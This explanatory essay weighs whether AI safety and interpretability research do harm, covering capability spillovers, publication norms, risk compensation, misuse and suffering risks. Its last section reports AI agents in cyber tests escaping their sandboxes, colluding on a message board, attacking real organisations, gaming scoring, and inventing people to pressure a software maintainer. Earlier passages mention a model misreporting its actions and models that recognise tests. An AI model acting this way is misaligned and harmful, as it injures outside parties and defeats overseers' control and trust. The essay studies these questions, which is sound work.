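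This was surprising, because these designs had solved the recall task almost perfectly. The toy task was too easy because it had only one question per text, always in the same place, and a vocabulary of fewer than 50 tokens. Real text requires many recalls at varying distances, from a vocabulary of thousands. Interpretability had helped the designers identify the right ability, but their test didn't measure it well, so Arora and colleagues devised a harder one.

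The line of work continued anyway. According to the survey *Advancing Intelligent Sequence Modeling* (2025), H3 was the first model to close most of the gap between state space layers and attention, and the main remaining limitation was that such layers treat every token the same way. Gu and Dao (2023), in *Mamba*, removed that limitation by making some of the matrices depend on the current token, which lets the model keep some information in its summary and discard the rest. They said they built on intuition from toy tasks, including induction heads, and they adapted H3's design for their model's basic block. Dao also co-wrote the H3 and Hyena papers. Their next version, Mamba-2, appeared in *Transformers are SSMs* (2024), which also reported experiments with the harder recall test.

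Mamba-2 layers are now part of large commercial models. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) describes a family of models built mostly from Mamba-2 layers and "expert" layers, which run only a few of their parts for each token, with a few attention layers. By Nvidia's own figures, the smallest model generated text 3.3 times as fast as Qwen3-30B-A3B, a transformer of similar size. The largest has 550 billion parameters (*Nemotron 3 Ultra*, 2026). Nvidia kept the hybrid design for the models in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026).

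So there is a traceable path from a safety-motivated finding of March 2022 to models on the market in 2026, but it is much less clear how much difference the finding made. Arora and colleagues trace associative recall to work published in 1969 and 1982, and machine-learning researchers were using it as a test by 2014. Researchers investigating why state space models were bad at language could have picked the same task without reading about induction heads.

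Gu and Dao also give a reason to think that the hard part was making the idea run efficiently, not coming up with it. They call letting a model select what to remember "quite natural" and note that earlier researchers had tried special cases of it. Most earlier state space models didn't use it because it ruled out the fast method of computing them, so Gu and Dao had to write a new algorithm that ran efficiently on graphics chips. Nvidia says it chose Mamba-2 layers for their efficiency and doesn't mention interpretability.

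If the induction-heads paper saved the designers of H3 a few months, the models of 2026 would probably look much the same without it, because the field would have had more than three years to catch up. The paper would have mattered much more if dangerous AI had arrived during those few months.

Another drawback is that the finding about induction heads in transformers contributed, at least a little, to models that researchers can't study in quite the same way. Induction heads are made of attention heads, and a Mamba-2 layer has none.

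### Does the 2023 claim still hold?

Hobbhahn and Chan meant "almost no effect" as a claim about what would have happened otherwise, and in that sense it still seems right for H3 and Hyena. It is no longer a good description of where the ideas went.

Interpretability researchers themselves tend to claim more. Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, responds to critics who say that the field hasn't improved AI. Christopher Potts, a Stanford linguist who works on language models, credits the discovery of induction heads with better state space models, H3 among them. His other examples include:

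- a 2013 method for seeing which parts of an image a network relied on, which its inventors used to find a record-breaking image classifier
- "register tokens", which improved transformers that process images
- studies of how transformers represent the position of a word, which helped make today's very long inputs possible.

He says that one could make a very long list, and he may be right, but he defines interpretability broadly, as any close analysis of how networks learn and behave, including informal analysis guided by intuition. By that definition most good engineers do interpretability, and the capability gains came largely from people who weren't working on AI risk and would have done the work anyway. The list is therefore weak evidence that interpretability done for safety has sped up AI substantially.

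Potts is harsher about the benefits. He thinks interpretability hasn't come close to making AI safer, though he is optimistic about the long run. His example is the ChatGPT update that flattered users. People noticed the fault from the model's behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by adjusting the model's training and instructions. As far as the public knows, nobody predicted the fault or found the fix by analysing the model's internals. If he is right, small side effects are less reassuring, because the benefits so far have also been small.

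He also recommends that the field "book some more concrete wins" in improving models and diversify away from AI safety. This is sensible as a way to gain respect and recruits, but it means that a leading interpretability researcher is asking for more of the effect that Hobbhahn and Chan worried about.

The effect of interpretability tools is the largest unknown. Companies disclose little about how they train their best models, so published papers are a poor guide to whether interpretability helps with training. Interpretability's influence on H3 can be traced through citations, but the influence of a debugging tool used inside a company couldn't be.

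### Does alignment rest on the same understanding?

Hobbhahn and Chan asked several alignment researchers for their views. Lucius Bushnaq, who works on interpretability, thought the field had done little for capabilities because it was "really bad" and had barely begun to explain what happens inside networks. He thought that to be confident of detecting deception, researchers probably need to understand language models well enough to write one by hand, in ordinary computer code, that performs about as well as GPT-2, a model from 2019.

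He expects that anyone with that much understanding could also build far more capable systems. Engineers found current designs mostly through poorly informed guesswork, and he sees little sign that these designs are close to the best that existing chips and data allow. Hobbhahn and Chan likewise think a tool's potential to improve capabilities is probably proportional to its usefulness for alignment.

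If interpretability starts to speed up AI at about the time it starts to work, its harmless record so far is weak evidence that it will stay harmless. Hobbhahn and Chan add that a few findings account for most of the good and most of the harm, so a researcher who has published five minor results without incident shouldn't conclude that a major one will be safe.

But a proportional relationship can still be favourable if the progress on alignment outweighs the harm from the capabilities that come with it. Bushnaq's argument shows that interpretability will have side effects, but not how large they will be relative to the benefits. Neel Nanda, who worked on the induction-heads paper, also expects the two kinds of usefulness to go together, but thinks interpretability is far better on balance than most capabilities work.

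Stephen Casper, another alignment researcher, points out that many methods that make networks easier to interpret, such as forcing them to divide their work into separate modules, also make them perform worse. This is evidence against a strict link between interpretability and better performance. Bushnaq could reply that these methods constrain a network without explaining it, and that explaining it is what would reveal better designs. Nobody has understood a large model well enough to test this.

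Better understanding might also change which capabilities people develop. Hobbhahn and Chan suggest that a world with efficient models that people understand could be safer than one in which companies build equally powerful models through scale and guesswork. They doubt such a world would last, because developers would soon modify the understandable designs by trial and error until nobody understood them.

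### Publish, share privately, or work on something else

Nanda wants interpretability to be a large, open field. He thinks that getting good at it is crucial, that it has room for many people, and that a "do no harm" standard would paralyse it. He worries about results that directly help someone build a stronger model, but thinks that predicting whether somebody will one day build on a basic insight is too hard to be worth the effort.

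He thinks the choice of research matters more than the choice to publish. If a result would be harmful to publish, the researcher should probably have worked on something else. He wants the field to give status to people who discover true things about models, and would be sad if it rewarded those who make models better. Casper agrees that work too risky to publish is often not worth doing, since it can leak or be copied. He adds that people who do risky work should have no financial stake in its outcome.

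This is good advice when a safer project would teach researchers about as much. It works less well if Bushnaq is right, because the riskiest findings would then be the ones alignment needs most, and a rule against working on them would prevent both harm and success at alignment. The advice also assumes that researchers can predict what they will find, but the Anthropic researchers who studied two-layer transformers probably didn't expect to help design a replacement for attention.

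Soares said that if he had "magic coordination powers", he would have a large interpretability community share results freely among its members, keep them from everyone else, and promise not to use them to advance capabilities until people understand intelligence well enough to do so wisely. In 2023, he thought the field was probably not close to insights that would greatly improve AI, and he accepted that secrecy would slow the field's growth. But he expected that a field on course to succeed would find such insights before it had made AI safe, and that it would need to be working privately by then.

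One commenter admired Anthropic's work on transformers but thought it was already "pretty harmful to publish", and cited Hyena as an example of what it inspires. He argued that capabilities are easier to improve than to understand, and that far more people are trying to improve them. Nanda replied that such work draws talented researchers into interpretability, a benefit that depends on how valuable recruitment is in general. The commenter conceded that not much had happened yet in either direction. Hyena's later record favours Nanda, but Mamba's success makes the commenter's worry look more reasonable than it did at the time.

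Secrecy also has practical problems. When another reader asked how a closed circle could extend beyond a single organisation, the commenter had no good answer, particularly for independent researchers. He suggested a website where authors choose their readers, perhaps with legal agreements. Bushnaq wanted researchers to start using confidentiality agreements early, including ones that rely only on honour, because organisations need time to build trust and may not have it later. AI companies employ many of the best interpretability researchers, but including them in a closed circle would be difficult because they have strong reasons to use what they learn.

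### Graded publication

Hobbhahn and Chan propose a compromise that depends on the finding. They describe four levels of publication, each with more readers than the last:

1. The researcher sends a private document to a few trusted people.
2. She posts it on LessWrong or the Alignment Forum, where an unusually large share of readers care about alignment.
3. She puts a paper on a public preprint server, which academics expect before they will treat something as research.
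4. She submits it to a major machine-learning conference, where most readers want to improve AI.

They advise caution by default, because nobody can take a finding back once it is on the internet. Findings with high potential to improve capabilities should start at the first level, and researchers can publish the rest widely straight away. Researchers who are unsure should ask someone more senior. Beginners working without a mentor needn't worry much, as a first project is very unlikely to produce anything dangerous.

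Suppose a researcher finds another circuit (a group of components that together perform a task) in a model that others have already studied, such as the one it uses to match brackets in computer code. Hobbhahn and Chan rate such work as very low risk. It adds to the evidence that models contain understandable parts but gives engineers almost nothing they could use to improve AI systems, so the researcher can submit it to a conference.

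Now suppose she works out how models in general store features, the concepts they respond to. Models seem to store more features than they have neurons, which researchers call superposition. Two neurons can hold three features if the features are directions 120 degrees apart. Fully activating one feature then adds −0.5 to the reading of each of the others, but this interference rarely matters if the features are seldom active together. A full account of superposition could let researchers read a model's concepts reliably. Hobbhahn and Chan think it could also lead to designs that cut the computation transformers need by a factor of ten. She should therefore begin with the private document.

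Invented numbers can illustrate why the two cases differ. Suppose the circuit does 1 unit of good for each safety researcher who reads about it and 0.01 units of harm for each other reader, while the general account does 10 units of good for each safety researcher and 5 units of harm for each other reader.

| Level | Safety readers | Other readers | Net value of the circuit | Net value of the general account |
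|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private document | 20 | 0 | 20 | 200 |
| Forum post | 300 | 200 | 298 | 2,000 |
| Preprint | 400 | 1,600 | 384 | −4,000 |
| Conference | 500 | 4,500 | 455 | −17,500 |

The circuit does more good at each level. The general account seems best as a forum post, but only if the post stays on the forum. Hobbhahn and Chan note that a post can reach a far wider audience, as Nanda's did when he described it on Twitter. One engineer at a large AI company could also be enough to cause most of the harm. Both points favour the private document, unless the good that 280 more safety researchers could do is worth that risk. Nanda thinks it is, calling superposition one of the biggest open problems in the field and well worth its effect on capabilities.

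Some findings are hard to classify. Induction heads are a circuit, and the first report of them concerned tiny models. But the designers of H3 found them useful because of the broader claim that they explain most in-context learning. That claim identified an ability that any rival to attention would need. A researcher following this procedure should therefore judge a result by its most general claim. She might publish the circuit and share the general claim privately for a while, though her paper would then leave out the reason the circuit matters.

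## Can a safety result that works still do harm?

A safety result could work as intended, be useless to anyone building a stronger model, and still make the world more dangerous because of how people respond to it. Critics have described four ways this might happen: companies might release AI too early, careful companies might fall behind careless ones, malicious people might gain an AI that obeys them, and an AI might end up with values close enough to ours to cause a great deal of suffering.

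### Releasing AI too early

The forum post *Mediocre AI safety as existential risk* quotes Ben Garfinkel's example of a robot that cleans houses as well as a person can. Getting it to clean the way its owner wants is largely an alignment problem, and nobody will want to deploy the robot until somebody solves it. Garfinkel thinks this is good news, because it gives companies a huge incentive to work on alignment and holds capabilities back until they do. The post warns that this may not hold capabilities back for long enough. A weak form of alignment may be enough to sell weak robots, and the profits would then pay for stronger robots that need better alignment.

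A safety result that works can do net harm only if companies would hold back a product they think is too dangerous, safety research can make the product acceptable to them, and they accept more risk than they should. The last condition is plausible because a company would suffer only a small part of the harm from a catastrophe. Suppose a company will release a system if the chance of catastrophe is below 5%, while a regulator acting for everyone would require it to be below 0.1%. Without safety research, release would carry a 20% chance of catastrophe, so the company keeps the system in the laboratory. Some research cuts the chance to 4%, though it would take more to reach the regulator's limit. The company releases the system, and the world faces a 4% risk where it faced almost none before.

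This is a form of risk compensation, in which people respond to a safer activity by taking more risk. *Notes on risk compensation* describes one simple model in which a laboratory's response cancels the whole benefit of safety work, and a variant in which the work backfires. It is easy to build a model with both properties. Let S be the amount of safety work and C the capability that the laboratory chooses, and let the chance of survival be 1 − C/S. The laboratory values life without AI at b, life with AI at b + C, and a catastrophe at zero, so it maximises

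(1 − C/S) × (b + C).

The laboratory's best choice is C = (S − b)/2, or no AI if S is less than b. When it chooses AI, the chance of survival is 1/2 + b/(2S). If b is zero, meaning that the laboratory thinks life without AI is no better than a catastrophe, the chance stays at 50% however much safety work anyone does. The table shows what happens if b is 10.

| Safety work (S) | Capability chosen (C) | Chance of survival | Chance of survival if C can't exceed 15 |
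|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 20 | 5 | 75% | 75% |
| 40 | 15 | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| 100 | 45 | 55% | 85% |
| 1,000 | 495 | 50.5% | 98.5% |

The laboratory gains at every step. When S rises from 10 to 20, for example, the laboratory's expected payoff rises from 10 to 11.25. If everyone else valued the outcomes as the laboratory does, the safety work would be worth doing even though survival became less likely. So the harm depends on the laboratory wanting AI more, or fearing catastrophe less, than the rest of us.

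The last column shows how much the outcome depends on whether the laboratory can keep raising capability. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model web app for AI governance* describes a model of competing AI companies that includes a limit on capability. In the model, competition makes risk compensation worse, because each company uses the extra safety to take risks that help it beat its rivals. This can cancel the entire benefit of a safety breakthrough. But a company that already builds the most capable AI it can cannot take these extra risks, so any safety improvement reduces the risk. Small improvements are therefore most useful when companies are reckless, and only large improvements are sure to help when companies are fairly careful.

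Total risk can rise in this model, but Modeling Cooperation thinks that is highly unlikely in practice because it requires restrictive assumptions. *Notes on risk compensation* is more pessimistic. It says the condition that makes safety improvements backfire in one version of its model is presumably typical. Modeling Cooperation's view seems closer to the truth for companies that are racing, since none of them can raise capability at will. However, OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra shows that a leading company sometimes holds back a model it could release.

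The weakest part of the argument is its assumption that companies would have delayed releasing their systems if the safety research hadn't been done. Microsoft released a Bing chatbot that threatened some users. If companies will release dangerous systems with or without the safety research, the research can only make those systems less dangerous.

### Gradual and sudden failures

The harm from releasing an AI system early depends on how AI systems fail as they become more powerful. If failures become more severe gradually, a cleaning robot might break a vase and its successor might flood a kitchen, and the company would find out what is wrong long before it built anything that could kill thousands of people. Each piece of safety research would then remove some harm, and an AI whose goals are nearly right would do less damage than one whose goals are badly wrong. Early release might make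 some accidents happen sooner, but people would learn from them.

If failures appear suddenly, a long record of safe products is weak evidence that the next one will be safe. This could happen if a new model gains several abilities at once, or if it learns to recognise tests and behaves well only during them. In that case, safety research on early robots would have prevented the small accidents that might have alarmed people, while making the robots profitable enough to fund the dangerous one.

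There is some evidence for both gradual and sudden failure. OpenAI's tests caught GPT-6.1 Astra misreporting its own actions before the fault could do much damage, which is what we would expect if failures are gradual. But the company's models have become better at telling when they are being tested, which makes a sudden failure harder to detect in advance.

Even if failures are sudden, safety research may still be worth doing. Suppose an AI would be either safe or catastrophic if deployed, and research raises the chance of a company deploying it from 50% to 80% because it looks safer. If alignment is moderately hard, and the research raises the chance of the AI being safe from 40% to 70%, the chance of catastrophe falls from 30% to 24%. But if alignment is so hard that the research raises the chance of safety only from 1% to 2%, the chance of catastrophe rises from 49.5% to 78.4%. So the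 case against safety research is strongest when alignment is very hard, failures give no warning, and the people who decide on deployment don't realise either.

The kind of research matters too. Companies will pay to stop their chatbots from making racist remarks because they get most of the benefit, so a charity that funds such work probably doesn't change the product's safety or release date much. Theoretical work on future systems is less likely to be done by someone else anyway, since every company can use the results and none has much reason to pay for them. It can therefore do more good, but also more harm if it solves the last problem that kept a nearly safe system from being sold.

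### Careful companies fall behind

Early release does harm because companies use safety results to move faster. A costly safeguard could do harm in the opposite way, by slowing down only the companies that care enough to use it. The forum post *Technical AI Safety Research Plausibly Increases P(doom) Absent Vastly More Advocacy* makes this argument. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe such as human extinction.) It has four premises:

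1. Companies with more capable AI improve it faster than companies with less capable AI.
2. Cautious companies develop capabilities more slowly than reckless ones.
3. Reckless companies are more likely to kill everyone.
4. Unless there is a strong movement for regulation, cautious companies will adopt more of the safeguards that outside researchers propose than reckless companies will.

Suppose researchers show that AI needs a further safeguard, but no government requires it. Only the cautious companies adopt it, and it slows them down. Investors then move their money to the leading companies, which also have the best AI to help with their research, and the gap widens until the cautious companies hardly matter. If safety research had been weak, the cautious companies would have used only their own safeguards, which cost them less, and stayed close enough to take the lead through luck or a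 breakthrough. The post therefore concludes that weak research is better than strong research when regulation is weak, though strong research with strong regulation would be best.

The author thinks the second premise is perhaps the weakest, but still defends it. Safety tests use computing power, and a company whose model fails them has to find the cause and retrain the model. Investors may see this as money that could have bought better performance, and cautious companies may turn down profitable contracts. The author's example is Anthropic, which had a dispute with the US Department of Defense and was designated a supply-chain risk, which stops federal contractors from using its products. This shows that caution can be expensive, but Anthropic was refusing to do certain work, which is different from adopting a safeguard that outside researchers devised.

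*Compute pricing and the AI safety tax* uses "safety tax" to mean the performance a developer gives up by spending on safety. The argument that a working safety result can do harm depends on the size of this tax. Suppose a cautious company and a reckless one are equally likely to be ahead when AI becomes dangerous. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if the cautious company is ahead and 30% if the reckless one is, so the overall chance is 20%. Researchers then devise a safeguard that halves the risk for any company that uses it.

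| Cost of the safeguard | Who adopts it | Chance that the cautious company is ahead | Overall chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard exists | Nobody | 50% | 20% |
| High | Cautious company | 30% | 22.5% |
| Nothing | Cautious company | 50% | 17.5% |
| Less than nothing, because it helps sales | Cautious company | 60% | 15% |
| Nothing | Both | 50% | 10% |

With these numbers, the safeguard does harm only if it lowers the cautious company's chance of being ahead from 50% to less than 40%. The companies must also differ a lot in how dangerous they are. If the cautious company's original risk were 28%, the same safeguard would reduce the overall risk from 29% to about 25%, because it would no longer matter much which company was ahead. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) reports the related result that subsidizing the more safety-conscious developers doesn't reliably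 make a race safer if they differ little from their competitors.

When a safeguard costs nothing, the second premise no longer applies to it, and the fourth becomes doubtful because even a reckless company has little reason to refuse it. When a safeguard helps sales, companies compete to adopt it, as several of OpenAI's rivals did with RLHF. The post's author accepts that businesses may prefer safer suppliers, but replies that the faults they care about, such as data leaks, may have little to do with human extinction. That reply is fair for some safeguards but not all, since a model that lies about its work is a problem for customers and everyone else.

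The author also considers whether reckless companies might suffer disasters that set them back further than caution sets back their rivals. The author replies that a dangerous AI might hide its faults until it was too late for the company to learn from them, and that if investors preferred safe companies, they would be paying for safety research and lobbying for stricter rules, which they don't seem to be doing. These replies support the second premise, but they don't show how far caution sets a company back. The author concedes that the leading companies have similar capabilities despite their differences on safety. Shelving a model set OpenAI back less than two months, although the company also paused some training that autumn.

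The argument applies best to research that shows companies need more safeguards. Research that makes existing safeguards cheaper reduces the safety tax, so it should help cautious companies keep up. The post acknowledges this possibility for safety tests that need less computing power. But a cheap safeguard that pleases customers is also the kind most likely to lead to early release. An expensive one avoids that danger, but companies are more likely to adopt it unevenly. A single safeguard is unlikely to cause both problems severely, though a moderately expensive one could cause a little of each.

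### An AI that obeys the wrong person

Even if every company adopted the same safeguards, somebody would still have to decide whom the AI should obey. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) describes a dilemma for AGI, which it defines as AI that does virtually every kind of intellectual work much better than people. A misaligned AGI might seize power, because power is useful for almost any goal. An aligned AGI would give that power to whoever controlled it, and probably nobody can be trusted with so much.

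Some philosophers think alignment creates a risk of harm by definition, since an aligned AI does what its operators want. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung disagree, arguing that the risk depends on the alignment target, the group whose goals the AI pursues. An AI aligned with one company's directors puts everyone else at risk, but one aligned with every being whose interests matter morally would have no outsiders to harm on the group's behalf.

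Alignment can also be static, meaning that an AI's goals match its target's current goals, or dynamic, meaning that they change as the target's goals do. A dictator with a long and changing plan needs dynamic alignment. An AI with fixed goals that included resisting misuse might refuse to help him, but if its designers had got those goals slightly wrong, they might not be able to correct them. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung therefore see a trade-off between preventing misalignment and preventing misuse. Many safety researchers want AI to be corrigible, meaning that people can change its goals, but a malicious person who got hold of a corrigible AI could change them too.

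They then ask how current methods affect misuse:

- RLHF usually aims to make a model helpful, honest and harmless. Helpfulness and honesty make it a better source of dangerous information. Training for harmlessness pulls the other way, but users keep finding ways around it, and a small amount of further training can remove it.
- Representation engineering inserts patterns into a model's internal activity to change its behaviour. It can make a model more honest or more deceitful. It needs access to the inside of the model, so designers can misuse it more easily than ordinary users can.
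- Robustness research has no equally direct route to misuse, although a perfectly robust model with bad goals would be hard to fix.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung conclude that some influential alignment methods probably make catastrophic misuse more likely, though they call the matter "necessarily speculative". Their main reason is that without any alignment, nobody could get an AI to carry out a complicated plan reliably.

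That may be true, but companies would have worked on obedience without any safety researchers, because ordinary customers, like tyrants, need AI that follows instructions. Companies have less commercial reason to train AI to refuse harmful requests. Without safety research, AI might therefore be nearly as obedient but less likely to refuse such requests. This argument works well for misuse by ordinary users, but less well for governments and AI companies, which can train a model to stop refusing or to refuse only what they choose.

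Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit*, argue that governments and companies are already misusing alignment research. They define misuse as use that violates internationally recognised human rights, or that serves a few powerful people at the expense of users who can't see what is happening. They describe three stages at which a developer can control a model.

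| Stage | Protective use | Use for censorship or manipulation | Cost and effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering the training data | Removes personal or unsafe material | Removes historical events or unwelcome opinions | Very expensive, but the model never learns the material |
| Further training (RLHF, or training on written principles) | Teaches the model to refuse dangerous requests | Teaches it to refuse political questions or favour an ideology | Moderate to high cost, and lasting, though people can get around it |
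| Controls during use (hidden instructions, output filters) | Blocks dangerous answers | Blocks criticism or slants answers | Cheap and quick, but superficial |

Most of their evidence comes from China. According to the reports they cite, the country's internet regulator requires companies to test their models with 20,000 to 70,000 questions, and to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 more that the models must refuse to answer. About half of the questions the models must refuse concern political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. Journalists watched one Chinese model, Yi-large, write an answer critical of Xi Jinping and then replace it with a refusal. Some Western models also give censored answers when people write to them in simplified Chinese, apparently because the state has already censored the Chinese text available for training.

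Their main example from a private company is Grok, xAI's chatbot. Elon Musk said publicly that he would "fix" answers he disagreed with, and the model's tone soon changed, apparently because of new hidden instructions. One was to be more "politically incorrect", and Grok later praised Hitler.

These cases show that people use alignment methods for censorship, but not how much censorship depends on safety research. States were filtering the internet by keyword long before chatbots existed, and anyone who runs a chatbot can give it hidden instructions. Ball and Hackemann themselves note that a government can ban foreign models, as China does. Better alignment methods probably matter mainly because they make censorship precise and hard to notice. People know when their government has blocked a chatbot, but they may not know when a chatbot has given them a slanted answer. The methods also let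 a censor offer people a useful chatbot, which is more attractive than a ban.

Ball and Hackemann nevertheless reject a halt to alignment research. They cite reported suicides that they link to chatbots with poor or missing alignment, and argue that unprotected models would make crime and terrorism much easier. As AI acts with less supervision, its mistakes will also do more damage before anyone can step in. They instead want independent audits, standard tests for censorship and political bias, competition between many models, and public education. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung likewise recommend measures that reduce both dangers, such as outside risk assessments before release and clear liability for harm. All these measures depend on the state to some extent, so they offer little protection where the state is the censor.

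### Almost the right values

The worst outcome discussed so far is an AI that kills everyone or helps a dictator. Some people worry more about outcomes with enormous amounts of suffering, which Sotala and Gloor (2017) call s-risks, or suffering risks, in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*. An AI that wiped out humanity to make paperclips would be a disaster, but it might have no reason to create anything that can suffer. MichaelStJules (2021) therefore asked, in *Why does (any particular) AI safety work reduce s-risks*, whether safety work that prevents extinction might make s-risks more likely.

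According to the near-miss argument, a safety result that works could still do harm by bringing an AI close to human values without getting them exactly right. An AI with values nothing like ours has little interest in minds, but one that has almost learned human values may create huge numbers of minds and treat them wrongly. Commenters on *Mediocre AI safety as existential risk* discuss two examples from Brian Tomasik, who writes about ways to reduce suffering. In SignFlip, an AI has a perfect description of human values, but a programming error or cosmic ray reverses a sign, so the AI minimises those values. In MisconfiguredMinds, people ask an AI to fill the universe with happy creatures, but it slightly misunderstands happiness and creates minds with severe depression.

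The risk of a near miss would then rise at first and later fall as alignment research progressed. With no alignment research, an AI's goals would have nothing to do with ours, so a near miss would be almost impossible, and perfect alignment would rule one out. The risk is greatest somewhere in between. Whether the next piece of research raises or lowers it depends on which side of the peak we are on, and nobody knows where the peak is.

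Someone who cares only about preventing suffering may oppose teaching an AI human values because of even a tiny risk of SignFlip. Suppose that without alignment, the future would contain a millionth of the suffering that is physically possible. Alignment could at best prevent that millionth, while SignFlip would cause nearly all the rest. Teaching an AI human values would then do more expected harm than good if it raised the chance of SignFlip by more than about one in a million. This conclusion depends heavily on the millionth, which is an invented figure, and on giving no weight to happiness. Anyone who also values the good things in an aligned future would weigh a very large benefit against the risk.

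A more practical objection concerns what would happen without safety research. One reply to MichaelStJules compares building AI to throwing a dart. The bullseye is a good future, some other parts of the board are terrible, and missing the board scores zero. Improving a hopeless aim to a poor one could do harm, because the dart would start to hit the terrible parts. But companies already train AI on human writing and judgements, and they will keep doing so because people want AI that understands them. If that means the dart will hit the board anyway, it is probably better to aim well. MichaelStJules wasn't convinced that getting closer to the bullseye reduces s-risks even then, and the analogy doesn't settle the question, since the terrible parts might lie right next to the bullseye.

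It is also not clear that an AI with nearly human values would cause more suffering than one with unrelated values. MichaelStJules notes that a paperclip-making AI might simulate suffering minds to get useful information, or might have to deal with other agents that care about suffering. An AI that had nearly learned human values might at least avoid torture. An AI that learned our present values perfectly could still cause suffering if those values are bad. *The moral blind spot in AI governance* warns that such an AI might preserve today's moral blind spots permanently.

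One commenter on *Mediocre AI safety as existential risk* asked for a more realistic example, because neither SignFlip nor MisconfiguredMinds seemed a likely result of doing 95% of the necessary alignment research. No one in the discussion gave one, though another commenter thought near misses could be an enormous concern, particularly if time is short and people try desperate methods. Perhaps the most realistic example is an AI that faithfully serves a few cruel people, which is again the misuse problem.

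Researchers can also try to make near misses less likely. *Why does any particular AI safety work reduce s-risks* points to "hyperexistential separation", the idea of designing AI so that no small error could make it cause something worse than extinction. One way to do this might be to give an AI a limited task instead of a complete account of human values. This work is also safety research, so the near-miss argument is a reason to do some kinds of safety research and avoid others. A commenter in the same discussion, who had also spent a lot of time on AI safety, warned that people with that background are probably biased towards thinking that such work does good, and most of the people who have answered these arguments share that background.

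### The case for stopping altogether

Some critics want safety researchers to stop work entirely. They argue that researchers mostly fix faults people can already see and understand, and that companies get these fixes for free and use them to sell and enlarge their models. On this view, the faults that remain are the ones nobody can foresee, so each success leaves us with a more powerful system whose problems are harder to solve.

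Ball and Hackemann also set out a libertarian case for stopping, which they don't accept. In this view, adults should be free to ask for whatever information they like, just as nobody expects Microsoft to check every document written in Word. People who hold this view may even welcome jailbreaks, the tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards, as insurance against censorship. The comparison with Word fails for the requests that worry safety researchers most, because Word doesn't teach anyone how to make a poison.

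Leaving visible faults unfixed might help with hidden ones, as the critics assume, if the visible faults made companies delay release. Otherwise, it would do nothing about the hidden ones. Stopping safety research would also end progress on safety, while Christiano estimates that it would slow capabilities only slightly. But his estimates leave out the benefit of faults that keep AI off the market, so they don't fully address concerns about early release.

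A research programme is often harder to stop than to start, because people whose salaries depend on it will defend it, and outsiders may not know enough to judge whether they are right. This weakens the argument, sometimes made by people who are unsure, that research should continue for now because stopping is easier than starting. But even during a temporary halt, experienced researchers would take other jobs and might not come back.

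A call for a voluntary halt to safety research would persuade mainly the people who worry most about AI, who tend to work on hidden faults, refusals and the control of untrustworthy models. AI companies would continue the research that makes their products obedient and pleasant to use, because customers pay for it. That is the safety research most likely to lead to early release, and it also gives a malicious government a chatbot that follows its orders.

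## Has safety testing itself caused harm?

A safety test can cause harm before it produces any results if the AI system being tested attacks someone outside the test. This happened in 2026 at OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models.

All three were measuring how well AI agents could carry out cyberattacks. In such a test, the agent typically has to break into a target computer and retrieve a hidden piece of data. Testers usually switch off the filters that block dangerous requests to a released model, to find out the most the model could do.

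### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face is a platform where people share AI models and datasets. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face disclosed an attack by an autonomous AI agent on 16 July and went to law enforcement without knowing whose agent it was. Five days later, OpenAI announced that its own models were responsible.

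In a technical report published in August, OpenAI said that the agents were taking a test called ExploitGym. They were supposed to work alone and without internet access, but they found ways to communicate and get online. Between 11 and 13 July they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, obtained credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. They also misused a customer's application at another cloud company and a user's account at a third. Agents later gained control of part of OpenAI's own research infrastructure.

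METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, investigated with help from Redwood Research. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the test. They had found a way to produce the right answers without doing the tasks, but wrongly assumed that the scoring program would check their method. They seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the scoring worked, so they gained nothing from it.

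In the transcripts, Wijk and colleagues found agents that recognised the attack as outside their task and joined it anyway. That looks worse than Fortune's (2026) account in July, which was that the AI didn't know it was hacking. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), other agents refused, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data.

The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts, so they left much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could also redact non-public information, though the investigators say they noted any important information it removed.

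### Anthropic's and AISI's tests

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 runs of its own cyber tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) disclosed that in six of those runs, Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but they were online because of a misconfiguration that neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the testing firm involved, had noticed. One model reached a database containing several hundred rows of a company's data. Another published a malicious program that ran on 15 real systems before the site hosting it took it down.

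The models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised this and carried on. Claude Mythos 5 wrote in its reasoning that the attack would be wrong on the real internet, then convinced itself that it was still in a simulation. A newer research model stopped. Anthropic thinks this may mean that more advanced models behave better, but warns that three isolated incidents are not a controlled comparison.

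Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth incident, from January, that the first search had missed. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts, including many from training, and found nothing else as severe.

AISI's case differs because the testers had deliberately given the agents internet access. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. In 10 of them, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Mythos 5 took 17 of these, in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. In the worst case, an agent invented several people to pressure the maintainer of a public software project into accepting malicious code. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm in the real world, but said that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

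Such incidents don't happen everywhere. METR (2026) found no evidence, in an initial scan of its own tests, that agents had hacked anyone.

### Was it safety research?

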